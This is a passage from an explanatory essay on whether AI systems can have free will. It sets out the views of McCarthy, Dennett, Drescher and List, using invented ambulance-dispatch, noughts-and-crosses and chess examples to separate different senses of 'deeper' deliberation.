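# Can artificial agents have free will, and does it matter how long they deliberate?

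## What do free will and depth of deliberation mean for a program?

Free will is a kind of control over one's actions that makes them "up to" the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), philosophers usually take this to mean that the agent could have done something else, that the agent was the real source of the action, or both. They have argued over both ideas since Plato and Aristotle, mostly with human beings in mind. Computer programs now take part in driving, medical and financial decisions, and some of them weigh their options for a long time before they act. List (2025) observes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that the question of whether such systems could have free will has received little attention compared with the large body of work on whether they could be conscious or behave ethically.

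Much of the interest in free will comes from moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one does. Levy (2024), in *Free Will*, defines free will as the kind and degree of control that agents need in order to be blameworthy or praiseworthy. Causing harm is not enough for blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect, and we may doubt that they deserve blame. A faulty program can also cause harm, but that doesn't settle whether the program can deserve blame.

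Blame also comes in stronger and weaker forms. The strong form rests on what the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert: an agent who understands that an act is wrong deserves blame just for having done it, whatever good or harm the blame does. A weaker form is answerability, which means others may reasonably ask the agent to justify what it did and to reconsider. Most of the debate about free will concerns the strong form. An agent could be answerable without deserving blame in the strong sense, and this might be true of machines.

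### Determinism and three positions on it

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that people often confuse it with fatalism and predictability. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what we do. Determinism doesn't imply this, because what we do is part of how later events come about. Determinism doesn't imply predictability either. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so a world could be deterministic even if nobody inside it could predict much of it. A programmer therefore can't tell whether determinism is true from her inability to foresee her program's next move. She also can't tell from a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because such a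 program could run just as reliably in a world with some chance in it.

Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument (1983) is the best-known explanation of why determinism would threaten free will. He argues that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Since neither of these is up to us, our acts would not be up to us either.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Older compatibilists, including Hobbes and Hume, took "she could have done otherwise" to mean "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to". But this condition also holds for a man whose agoraphobia makes him unable even to choose to go outside. He would have gone outside if he had chosen to, but he was not free to go.

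Many compatibilists now appeal instead to reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Levy defines a reason as a consideration for or against an action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version, the most detailed, sets two conditions on the mechanism that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must be receptive, which requires an agent who can understand reasons, including moral ones. It must also be reactive, meaning that in some possible situation with the same laws of nature and the same mechanism, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The agoraphobic man fails the second condition because no reason, however strong, would make him go outside.

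Libertarianism, unrelated here to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires some undetermined choices. The agent must be able to choose differently even with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed. Levy notes that incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out free will, typically accept that a free agent must respond to reasons. They deny that responding to reasons is sufficient for free will.

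Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will that deserved blame would require. Some sceptics argue from determinism. Others, called hard incompatibilists, think chance would not provide this free will either, because if nothing about the agent settles which way an undetermined decision goes, the agent has gained no control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that sceptics can still call wrongdoers to account in order to protect others, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. On this view, a program that lacks free will is in the same position as everyone else.

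Compatibilism is clearly the most common view of free will among academic philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey from late 2020 in which 59.2% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% "no free will", while 11.4% gave other answers. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse several answers.) Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, and the sample leans heavily towards people who work in English, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The question did not mention machines, and a compatibilist about people may well think that existing programs lack something else that free will requires. But if compatibilism is true, the fact that a program runs deterministically is not enough to show that it cannot be free.

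### Deliberation in a program

Deliberation is the process of weighing options to decide what to do. A program deliberates when it evaluates each of several possible actions and then acts on the result. A reactive agent goes straight from input to action. The simplest kind uses a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each situation with an action, so it doesn't compare options when it acts.

Computer scientists have built both agents that reason explicitly and agents that simply react for decades. Michael Wooldridge's lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* date the first kind to 1956, the second to 1985, when problems with symbolic reasoning prompted the change, and hybrids of the two to 1990. A typical agent that reasons explicitly takes in an observation, revises its beliefs, generates options, filters them against its goals and existing intentions, and then picks an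 action. These steps take time, and in fast-changing surroundings such agents often failed because they could not revise their plans quickly enough. More deliberation therefore does not necessarily make a better agent.

Wooldridge defines a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of its world and makes decisions by reasoning with those symbols. Read strictly, this would exclude most neural networks, which store their knowledge in numerical weights rather than explicit symbols. The broader sense of deliberation, weighing options by any means, suits the question of free will better, because we call people thoughtful without checking whether their brains use symbols.

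In an invented example of this contrast, a dispatch program must send one of two ambulances to a caller, and it has information that a second call is on the way. The program's goal is to keep waiting times down. If it sends ambulance A, the first caller will wait 5 minutes and the second will wait 20. If it sends ambulance B, the first will wait 8 minutes and the second will wait 6.

A reactive version might follow the rule "calls from the north side go to A" and ignore the minutes. A deliberative version uses look-ahead: it computes what would follow from each possible action before choosing one. With one step of look-ahead, it compares 5 with 8 and sends A. With two steps, it compares 5 + 20 = 25 with 8 + 6 = 14 and sends B.

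The second step changes what the program responds to as well as what it does. Suppose sending A would make the next caller wait 5 minutes instead of 20. The two-step total for A falls to 10, below B's 14, and the two-step program switches to A. The one-step program sends A in either case, and would do so even if the next caller had to wait 200 minutes. So looking further ahead lets one more consideration affect the action, which resembles the reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require. The two-step program is much further from meeting their other condition, because adding four numbers does not amount to understanding why it matters that a sick person waits.

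### Four senses of depth

The two-step program deliberates more deeply than the one-step program in one sense. But "deeper" deliberation can mean any of four things: the agent looks more steps ahead, compares more options, uses more time or computation, or examines its own goals and reasoning.

The last of these has a long history in the theory of free will. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that free will depends on an agent's higher-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or act on. An addict who craves a drug but wishes not to act on the craving has such a desire. On accounts that grew out of Frankfurt's work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls identification accounts, people determine their own actions when they act from motives they identify with. Looking further ahead does not by itself give an agent higher-order desires or make it identify with its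 motives.

Five versions of the dispatch program show how the senses come apart.

| Version | Steps ahead | Options compared | Computation when the call comes in | Examines its goal | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with "B" stored for this situation | 0 | 0 | one retrieval | no | B |
| One-step program | 1 | 2 | one comparison | no | A |
| Two-step program | 2 | 2 | two additions, one comparison | no | B |
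| Two-step program that repeats its sums a thousand times | 2 | 2 | a thousand times as much | no | B |
| One-step program that first asks whether the first caller's wait is the right thing to minimise, and decides that it is | 1 | 2 | one comparison and the check | yes | A |

The lookup table sends the same ambulance as the two-step program, but without comparing anything. Someone may have done the calculations when writing the table, but then the deliberation happened earlier and outside the program. We can't tell from the action alone which kind of program chose it.

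The number of options and the number of steps can also vary independently. With fifty ambulances on the road, the one-step program compares fifty options but looks only one step ahead. A program with *b* choices at each of *d* steps faces *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possible sequences of actions. Two choices at each of ten steps give 1,024 sequences, and ten choices at each of three steps give 1,000. A program that checks every sequence would do roughly the same work in both cases, although it looks more than three times as far ahead in the first.

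A program's running time is only loosely related to how much it computes. On a computer half as fast, the same program takes twice as long but considers nothing new. Repeating the same calculation a thousand times uses more computation, but adds no new option, consequence or doubt. This matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because some have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it increases computation, but whether it adds depth in any other sense has to be tested.

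The two-step program's choice also depends on its goal, which counts every minute of waiting equally, whoever is waiting. Sending B makes the first caller wait 3 minutes longer and saves the next caller 14. If the first caller's heart has stopped and the next has a sprained ankle, those 3 minutes may well outweigh the 14, which would make A the better choice. The program would choose A only if it counted a minute for the first caller as worth more than 14/3, or about 4.7, minutes for the second. Looking further ahead with equal weights would not correct this by itself, so the program or somebody else has to check whether the weights are right.

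So the claim that an agent "deliberated more" is incomplete until somebody says more of what. It also tends to confuse the question of whether an agent has to deliberate at all to have free will with the question of whether more deliberation, in any of the four senses, brings more freedom or more responsibility. These questions need separate answers. On the first, the computer scientist John McCarthy tied free will in a machine to comparing the consequences of its possible actions, which even the one-step dispatcher does in a small way. Someone could agree that a single comparison is enough for free will and hold that an hour of further thought adds nothing. Someone could also hold that people often act freely on impulse, without deliberating, and still think that a planned wrong deserves more blame than a sudden one.

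## Does looking one step ahead already make a program free?

On the simplest account of free will in a machine, looking one step ahead is enough to make a program free. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) divides decision-making into two parts, both of which can be completely deterministic. The first part works out which actions are possible and what would result from each. The second picks the action whose result the agent prefers, and the agent does it. On McCarthy's account, an agent that decides this way has simple deterministic free will, while a reactive agent does not, however well it acts.

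The one-step dispatch program would have free will on McCarthy's account. He expected some readers to object, and he offered them the term "imitation free will" if their philosophy forbade calling it real. He deliberately didn't require the agent to be conscious of its choices or able to talk about them, because he wanted to understand the simplest case before the complicated ones.

### The theory in two formulas

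McCarthy stated the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. For an agent with two possible actions, it consists of two formulas:

`Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)`

`Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2`

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `actor` | the person, animal or machine that decides |
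| `s` | the situation the actor is in |
| `a1`, `a2` | the two actions open to the actor |
| `Result(a1, s)` | the situation that would follow if the actor did a1 in s |
| `Prefers(actor, x, y)` | the actor prefers situation x to situation y |
| `Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)` | the action the actor picks in s |
| `Does(actor, a, s)` | the event of the actor doing a in s |
| `Occurs(e, s)` | event e happens in s |

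The first formula means that the actor does whatever it chooses. The second means that it chooses a1 if it prefers the result of a1 to the result of a2, and otherwise chooses a2. Since "otherwise" includes ties, the formulas always determine the choice.

McCarthy's example is a man he calls greedy John. In situation S0, John can do A1, which leads to S1, where he has $2 million, or A2, which leads to S2, where he has $1 million. John always prefers situations in which he has more money, so `Prefers(John, S1, S2)` is true. The second formula then gives A1 as his choice, and the first gives `Occurs(Does(John, A1, S0), S0)`, which means that John does A1.

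A theory that states only what would follow from A1 and A2 doesn't settle which of them John will do. McCarthy calls such a theory non-deterministic, because it describes time as branching into several possible futures. The rule for choosing then picks one branch. So a deterministic agent can contain a non-deterministic theory of its own options and use it to calculate, without contradiction, because the branches are only rough sketches in the agent's model. S2, for example, never comes about, but John has to represent it in order to reject it, and his representation is little more than a bank balance.

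### What "could" means to a planner

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses the same idea to explain why people feel free. He starts from a simple planning program with a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The program searches forward from the start and labels each state "reachable" once it finds a way to get there. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, it labels both destinations reachable. The actions must be labeled reachable from the beginning, or the program would have nothing to search.

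Yudkowsky thinks that human brains run a planner of this sort, and that the feeling "I could do that" is what the label feels like from the inside. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action except one is impossible, which seems to contradict the feeling. But the planner can't simply skip to the one action it will end up choosing. Finding out which action that is *is* the work, and to do it the planner has to suppose each action in turn and compute what would follow. (For Blum and Blum (2022), the fact that such computation takes time is the key to free will in a deterministic world.)

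McCarthy (2000) had earlier defined "can" without mentioning feelings or labels. To find out what one part of a system can do, we disconnect its outgoing signals and imagine setting them ourselves. The part can bring about any result that some sequence of those signals would produce. In his example, three tiny machines send each other numbers. Machine 1 sends a 2, which moves machine 2 from state 0 to state 2. Machine 2 can never go back down, so it will never be in state 1. If machine 1 had sent a 1 instead, machine 2 would have gone to state 1. But nothing machine 3 sent could have put it there, because the 2 from machine 1 would still have carried it past state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1 but won't, and machine 3 can't, although everything in the system is deterministic.

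An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still deny that the agent is free, because a planner has to treat its options as open whether or not they are. Yudkowsky himself accepts that a man "could" jump off a cliff even if his brain makes it physically impossible that he will ever choose to. He suggests that "could" here is short for "could if he wanted to". This is very close to the older compatibilist condition, which the agoraphobic man satisfies without being free to leave his house. I think the label explains well why options look open to someone who is still deciding, but it is a much weaker argument that the person is free to take them.

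Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, challenges the Consequence Argument's premise that the remote past is not up to us. He defines a property P, which a state of the universe has if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had P a billion years ago, and if he lowers it, the universe lacked P. Drescher grants that he neither changes nor causes the past, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about P as about his hand, because in both cases he can ask what would be the case if he acted and then act accordingly. A defender of the Consequence Argument can accept that equivalence and reply that since Drescher has no choice about P, he has none about his hand either.

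### How much depth the account requires

McCarthy held that the simplest form of free will involves branching only once. People and chess programs go further by considering a move, the opponent's possible replies, and the choices each reply would leave. He counted this kind of search as an aspect of free will in the world, but not as a requirement for it. The two-step dispatcher therefore has simple deterministic free will, and so does the one-step version, though it doesn't look as far ahead.

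McCarthy's 2000 paper treats free will as a matter of degree, giving a car none, a chess program a minimal kind and a human being a lot. List comes to the opposite verdict on chess computers. McCarthy thought a chess program would have more free will if it represented its choices in a richer way. The usual program tries the moves one at a time, scores each one and compares only the scores. A human player compares the consequences in detail and also considers the set of available moves as a whole, noticing, for example, that a position is cramped. McCarthy thought that a program as good as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but with a millionth of the computation would very likely need a more elaborate choice structure, and so more free will.

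If he was right, an agent could be freer while computing far less. But this was a guess, and a program might also compute less because it judges positions more accurately, without having a richer picture of its choices.

McCarthy also proposed a way to compare how free an agent is in two situations. An agent is at least as free in situation s1 as in s2 if it can bring about, with a single action in s1, every condition it could bring about with a single action in s2. For example, driving to work instead of cycling gives someone the option of shopping on the way home. This measure doesn't depend on how long the agent deliberates. People sometimes choose to limit their options, as when they burn bridges or make wedding vows, and McCarthy admitted that he couldn't yet formalise when doing so makes sense.

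On this account, practice reduces the exercise of free will. Comparing consequences is too slow for many situations, and McCarthy observed that training often serves to replace it with an automatic reaction. A master who plays a chess move on sight does not exercise free will, even though a beginner who works out the same move does. This result is less strange if free will belongs to particular episodes of deciding, since the master can still stop and compare moves when a position requires it.

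According to McCarthy, Daniel Dennett, the philosopher he discusses most, argued that a system must be complex to have free will. McCarthy disagreed and offered greedy John as perhaps about the simplest system that has it. His earlier paper opens with "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. He argued there that even rather simple computer systems can represent that thought and act on it.

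Neither McCarthy nor Dennett saw significant free will in a blink reflex, though evolving one lets an animal avoid injuries that it couldn't avoid before. McCarthy did see it in an animal that weighs the danger to its eyes before deciding whether to go through some bushes. The two disagreed over complexity partly because they wanted different things from the concept of free will. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which an agent has to protect from anyone who would turn it into a puppet. Greedy John has no such protection, because anyone who can change his beliefs about the two payoffs can decide what he does.

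### The same moves from a search and from a table

Noughts and crosses is a hard case for McCarthy's account. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 arrangements, few enough for a programmer to store a move for each. Suppose crosses fill the top left and top middle squares, the top right is empty, and it is cross's turn. A searching program tries each empty square, finds that the top right completes a line, and plays there. A second program looks up the arrangement in its table and plays the move stored there, which is also top right. The two programs make the same move in every position, but for McCarthy only the searching program has free will, because free will depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour.

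Other definitions don't distinguish a program that searches from one that reads its moves from a table. In *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?*, McAllester (2005) argued that a chess program "could" make any legal move, and that free will is just having options. Both programs have the same legal moves, so both would have free will. A reader objected that a thrown rock would have it too, since it has the "option" of going in various directions. McAllester could answer that a chess program considers its moves and a rock doesn't, but that would add a requirement beyond having options. McCarthy's 2000 definition of "can" also fails to distinguish the two programs, because it depends on where a machine sits in a system and not on what happens inside it.

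In *Good and Real*, the AI researcher Gary Drescher (2006) makes much the same distinction as McCarthy, between situation-action machinery and prediction-value machinery. In *Reason*'s interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*, Dennett compares the first kind to a person who keeps a list of rules in his wallet and consults it for important decisions without knowing why the rules are there. The second kind looks ahead and chooses by how much it values each outcome. Dennett calls it "much more free than the other".

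Drescher illustrates the second kind with a creature in a simulated world that can move one way to get fruit or the other way and fall off a cliff. It goes for the fruit because it has worked out what would happen at the cliff. In his view, the creature really chooses even though the outcome was already settled, just as a computer really adds a list of numbers even though the sum was already settled.

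But if a program that searches is free, it seems odd that storing the results of its search should take that freedom away. Suppose a programmer runs the program on every position, saves its answers in a table and deletes the search. The new program responds to every change on the board as the old one would have, so it plays every possible game the same way.

One reply is that the program still compared its options, only earlier, as with the dispatcher's lookup table. This reply also applies to a program that searches a position once, stores its answer and reads it off the next time. It made its choice during the search and carried it out later, much as a person who resolves on Monday to refuse a bribe may refuse it on Friday without thinking.

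A better reply is that the new program can no longer adapt when the goal changes. Suppose the players now try to *avoid* completing a line. If we reverse the searching program's preference, it will avoid the top right square on its next move. The new program will keep playing there until someone supplies a new table, because its table still lists "top right". The programs behave identically only while the goal and the rules stay fixed, because the searching program uses its goal each time it moves, whereas the table contains only the moves that the old goal favoured.

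The objector can ask for a larger table, with separate entries for each goal and each set of rules. The table grows with everything that might vary, and chess positions alone are too many to list. McCarthy noted that Ken Thompson had built lookup tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces, but at the time he considered direct lookup infeasible beyond that. Size is only a practical obstacle, though. If a table did cover every goal and rule, the lookup program would respond to every change just as the look-ahead program does, and they would differ only in how they reached their moves. McCarthy would still call only the look-ahead program free. Someone who values freedom because it lets an agent respond to reasons would have little cause to agree.

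### Could an experiment find free will in an ape?

Since behaviour alone can mislead, McCarthy proposed an experiment that would make a memorised rule an unlikely explanation. An ape can push a lever left or right to knock a prize off either side of a shelf. The prize then hits a baffle that deflects it to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. With one baffle, it might learn which way to push for each setting, so McCarthy suggested six baffles, set at random before each trial. Each baffle has two settings, which gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations, and the ape trains on 32 of them. McCarthy thought that if it then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it can predict the bounces.

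Luck would be easy to rule out, because an ape that guessed would get about 16 of the 32 new combinations right, and would get 24 or more right in only about one of every 286 tests. A bigger worry is that the ape could use a shortcut. If the last baffle alone decided who gets the prize, the ape could ignore the other five, so the experimenter would have to make every baffle matter. Success would also be more direct evidence that the ape predicts outcomes than that it compares them. The ape might follow the path from one lever position, see that the prize would reach its rival, and push the other way without working out what would happen there.

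In *A novel test of planning ability*, Tecwyn and colleagues (2013) gave apes a task with a similar structure, where they had to rotate paddles to move a reward within reach. The researchers concluded that great apes can plan step by step but not in advance of action. That might be enough for McCarthy, who asked for only one branching, if the apes compared the results of different rotations at each step. McCarthy doubted that animals make such comparisons, except perhaps in rare cases, although Dennett had told him of experiments suggesting that apes sometimes do.

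McCarthy imagined looking inside a frog's brain for evidence of free will. Suppose a brain area responds to the taste of a fly in the frog's mouth, and responds weakly in the same way when the frog merely sees the fly. If a frog that saw two flies activated this area for each in turn and then consistently chose according to taste, he would give up his belief that frogs lack free will. The same kind of evidence would distinguish the two noughts-and-crosses programs, which make the same moves through different internal processes.

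### Praise and blame

None of this makes greedy John a fitting target of blame. McCarthy set credit and blame aside in 2000, and in the later paper he called them an advanced notion that requires more structure, such as a distinction between good and bad actions or outcomes. His two formulas include only what the actor prefers, and he deferred a substantial theory of preference. If A1 earned John his $2 million by poisoning a well, he would still choose it, because he compares only money.

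An old legal test of insanity is whether the accused was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts. McCarthy thought this was essentially his own test for the absence of free will. But the traditional rule also excuses people who didn't know that what they were doing was wrong, and comparing consequences doesn't require that knowledge. McCarthy didn't know whether all praise or blame for robots is artificial, but he thought one might praise a robot to get it to do more of the same.

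## Must a system be best explained as a choosing agent to be free?

McCarthy decided whether a program has free will by looking at how it arrives at its move, whereas List looks at how we can best explain what a system does. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (*Synthese*, 2025), he sets three conditions for free will and argues that we have reason to think a system meets them when we can best explain its behaviour by treating it as an agent that makes choices. He proposes the same test for people, animals, companies and programs, and leaves open whether any existing program passes.

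### The three conditions

The first condition is intentional agency, which means that the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. The second is alternative possibilities, meaning that the system could take different courses of action. The third is causal control, meaning that the system's own beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. List assumes that free will requires all three and nothing more, allowing for some fine-tuning. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker who hurts somebody.

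Researchers disagree about whether language models meet even the first condition. A model may contradict itself when users word the same question differently, and critics have called such systems "stochastic parrots", meaning that their output fits their input statistically without any stable beliefs behind it. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate picture of the world is useful for predicting text, so training a model to predict could produce beliefs as a by-product. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates. This is evidence of representation but little evidence of desires, since a system can represent a place without wanting to go there. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore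 (2025) deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. List's definition is easier to satisfy because it doesn't depend on where a goal came from.

List argues that agents must have alternative possibilities because the way we explain their choices assumes them. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could have chosen any of several parties, considered them in light of her preferences, and picked one on that basis. Without the first assumption, the other two make no sense. People ask questions of the same form about AI systems, such as why a car drove through a junction rather than stopping.

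Dennett, whose work inspired the account, sometimes held that free will doesn't need alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. Luther still seems to have acted freely. List thinks that Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

For causal control, List uses a definition of a difference-making cause that consists of two counterfactuals. A mental state is the difference-making cause of a person's action if:

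1. without that mental state, the person would not perform the action;
2. with that mental state, in other similar circumstances, the person would also perform it.

If I intend to vote "yes" in a committee, I raise my arm, and if I don't intend to, I don't. When a doctor taps my knee with a hammer, my leg moves regardless of what I intend, so my intention isn't the cause. For a program, the question is whether its actions vary more systematically with its goals and representations or with the low-level details of its computation.

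### One state, several continuations

A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, since its exact state fixes what it does next. List doesn't want to solve this by reinterpreting "could have done otherwise" as "would have done otherwise if things had been slightly different", which he thinks weakens the notion of free will. His solution comes from *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (List 2014), which distinguishes what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent.

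He begins with the fact that we can describe the same system at different levels. A micro-state of a computer specifies every binary operation in its circuits, while a macro-state specifies only coarser facts, such as what the program represents and what it is trying to achieve. Many micro-states can realise one macro-state, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. What counts as possible then depends on which state we hold fixed. A deterministic system has one possible future given its micro-state, but it may have several given only its macro-state, because different micro-states within that macro-state may lead to different futures.

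For example, suppose the exact state of a small program is a number from 1 to 9. At each tick of its clock, the program adds 3 to that number, and it stops when it reaches 7, 8 or 9. At the agent's level, we describe states 1, 2 and 3 as "still deciding", 4 and 5 as "intends to send A", 6 as "intends to send B", 7 and 8 as "sends A", and 9 as "sends B".

| Exact state at the start | After one tick | After two ticks | What happens at the agent's level |
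|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | decides on A, then sends A |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | decides on A, then sends A |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | decides on B, then sends B |

Each number has exactly one successor, so the program is deterministic in its micro-states. But "still deciding" has two possible successors, "intends to send A" and "intends to send B". The program is therefore indeterministic at the agent's level, which is the level List considers relevant to free will.

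The same numbers show why he thinks an intention can be a better cause than the physical state that realises it. Suppose the program passes through state 4 and sends A. If it had lacked the intention to send A, it would have been in state 6 and sent B. With the intention, it sends A whether it is in state 4 or 5. The intention therefore satisfies both counterfactuals. State 4 fails the first, because if the program had not been in state 4, it might have been in state 5 and still sent A.

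The obvious objection is that the branching only reflects ignorance, since anyone who could read the number 3 would know that B was coming. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* (2022), replies that this only restates the micro-level determinism he has already granted. Indeterminism at the agent's level means that the *macro-state* doesn't fix what follows, and in the example it doesn't. He also thinks scientists are right to treat indispensable higher-level patterns as real. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, but nobody concludes that it is an illusion. He and Marcus Pivato also described a hypothetical system with no bottom level, deterministic at every even-numbered level and indeterministic at every odd-numbered one. It would make no sense to ask whether such a system was deterministic without naming a level.

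An incompatibilist can accept that the branching is real but deny that it is the kind freedom requires. When the program starts in state 3, the branching means only that some program in the same agent-level state sends A, not that this one can. Libertarians hold everything up to the moment of choice fixed, while List holds only part of it fixed.

The branching also depends on how we group the states. If we put state 3 in its own group, the branching disappears. List would say that the right groups are those our best theories of agents use, which sort states by beliefs, desires and options. But a reliable program may then have no branching at either level. For example, the two-step dispatcher sends ambulance B. If its agent-level state includes the waiting times and the goal of keeping the total down, every micro-state in that group leads to B.

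List has an answer that doesn't rely on grouping. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he'll order a soft drink, but he insists that the choice is still up to him. He distinguishes the options an agent *could* choose from the one it *will* choose, and says that freedom requires more than one option, not a random choice among them. But he takes these options from decision theory, and a sceptic can say that the agent merely imagines them. List replies that decision theorists separately study "consideration sets", the options an agent pays attention to, which suggests that they think the full set of options is available. That's a fair reading of decision theory, but a theorist can count "order wine" as an option without deciding whether someone whose choice is determined could order it, so the incompatibilist's question remains.

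Menges (2021) says in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description* that many authors have recently argued that determinism at one level doesn't rule out free will at another. List had said that a critic could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agent's level. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, tries to show this with a probabilistic model built on assumptions he thinks List is committed to. *No Easy Compatibilism* examines the approaches of List, Ned Markosian and Scott Sehon, and finds all three interesting but unsuccessful. The levels argument is the most contested part of List's account. A compatibilist who thinks free will doesn't require real alternatives could drop it and keep the rest.

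### From Dennett's definition to List's evidence

We take the intentional stance towards a system when we explain its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. We don't need to do this for the planets, whose orbits we can calculate from physics, but we do for people. List imagines asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. Both succeed. A physicist who tracked every particle in both drivers and both cars would struggle to say what the two journeys had in common, but we can say it easily if we suppose that each driver understood the request and intended to fulfil it.

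Dennett used the intentional stance to define agency. Anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance is by definition an intentional system. List told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* that this is too instrumentalist, because it makes agency depend on the observer. Under Dennett's definition, if we find it useful to say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, that settles the question of whether it is an agent.

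List therefore treats the success of the stance as *evidence* of agency. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity is not the same thing as its usefulness in explanations. He makes the same point with a driving licence, which is evidence that its holder can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. Unlike Dennett's definition, this view leaves room for error. A licence holder may have forgotten how to drive, and plenty of people without a licence can drive. Similarly, a system could be an agent even if nobody has yet explained it as one.

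List is less clear about how good the evidence must be. In the first draft, from December 2024, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as a choosing agent. In the final version he asks for "good explanatory reasons", but he also says that we should not ascribe free will unless the agent view is *clearly superior* to the alternatives. These standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a navigation program sends drivers on a detour because it has received a false report that a bridge is closed. "It believes the bridge is closed" is a good explanation, and for most drivers the best one, but it isn't indispensable, because an engineer could explain the detour by tracing the false report through the code.

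### Would a deeper search make a chess computer free?

List's account doesn't require an agent to deliberate for long. He allows the evaluation of options to be anything from slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive, so a snap decision can be as free as a long-considered one. He thinks judgements of free will may come in degrees, depending on how rich the system's agency is, how wide its range of choices is and how much control it has over its actions. Deliberation time isn't one of these factors, though more of it might help with any of them.

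List's example of a system without free will is a chess computer, which McCarthy had credited with a minimal kind of free will. It picks the legal move that scores best on an objective function, the formula that represents its goal. List points out that we could also describe the machine as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each board position to the next. He thinks this description, which doesn't mention choices or goals, explains the behaviour equally well and is by some standards simpler. Since we don't need to treat the machine as an agent, he thinks we'd be over-interpreting it if we ascribed free will to it. He says the same of the thermostat.

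In the noughts and crosses puzzle, McCarthy called only the searching program free. On List's test, neither that program nor the one with the table has a good claim to be free, because the table is a complete and fairly short explanation of what both do.

Chess is harder, because nobody could write out the rule as a table. In practice we would have to state it as "play whichever move the search scores highest", which brings back the objective function. List acknowledges in a footnote that someone might argue for this reason that we haven't really eliminated the language of choice. If that argument works, his chess computer is more like human agents than he suggests.

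Searching further ahead does little to change the verdict. Suppose a program has 30 legal moves at every turn. Looking four moves ahead gives 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000 sequences, and looking twelve ahead gives 30<sup>12</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A programmer can turn the shallow search into the deep one by changing one number in the code, so someone who can explain the shallow program without mentioning beliefs or desires can explain the deep one in the same words. The deep search would take far longer to trace by hand, but nobody would trace 810,000 sequences by hand either, and List doesn't treat that as a reason to call the shallow program a choosing agent.

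List would change his verdict if a system were so complex that non-intentional explanations became practically infeasible. He would then treat it as he treats people. But complexity alone can't be enough. A hurricane is too complex to explain molecule by molecule, but attributing desires to it doesn't explain it any better. A million lines of code may be so badly organised that no engineer can understand them, but that doesn't make the code an agent. The explanation in terms of beliefs and goals also has to succeed. It succeeds with the taxi driver because one intention accounts for thousands of different movements, and would account for different ones if a road were closed. A chess computer's goal explains only moves on a board, however many moves ahead the computer looks.

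A program that handles a wider range of goals and situations might therefore have a better claim to free will on List's account than one that searches longer. Extra computation would matter indirectly, if it let a program represent more of its surroundings or pursue a goal in more ways.

### Does the verdict depend on who is explaining?

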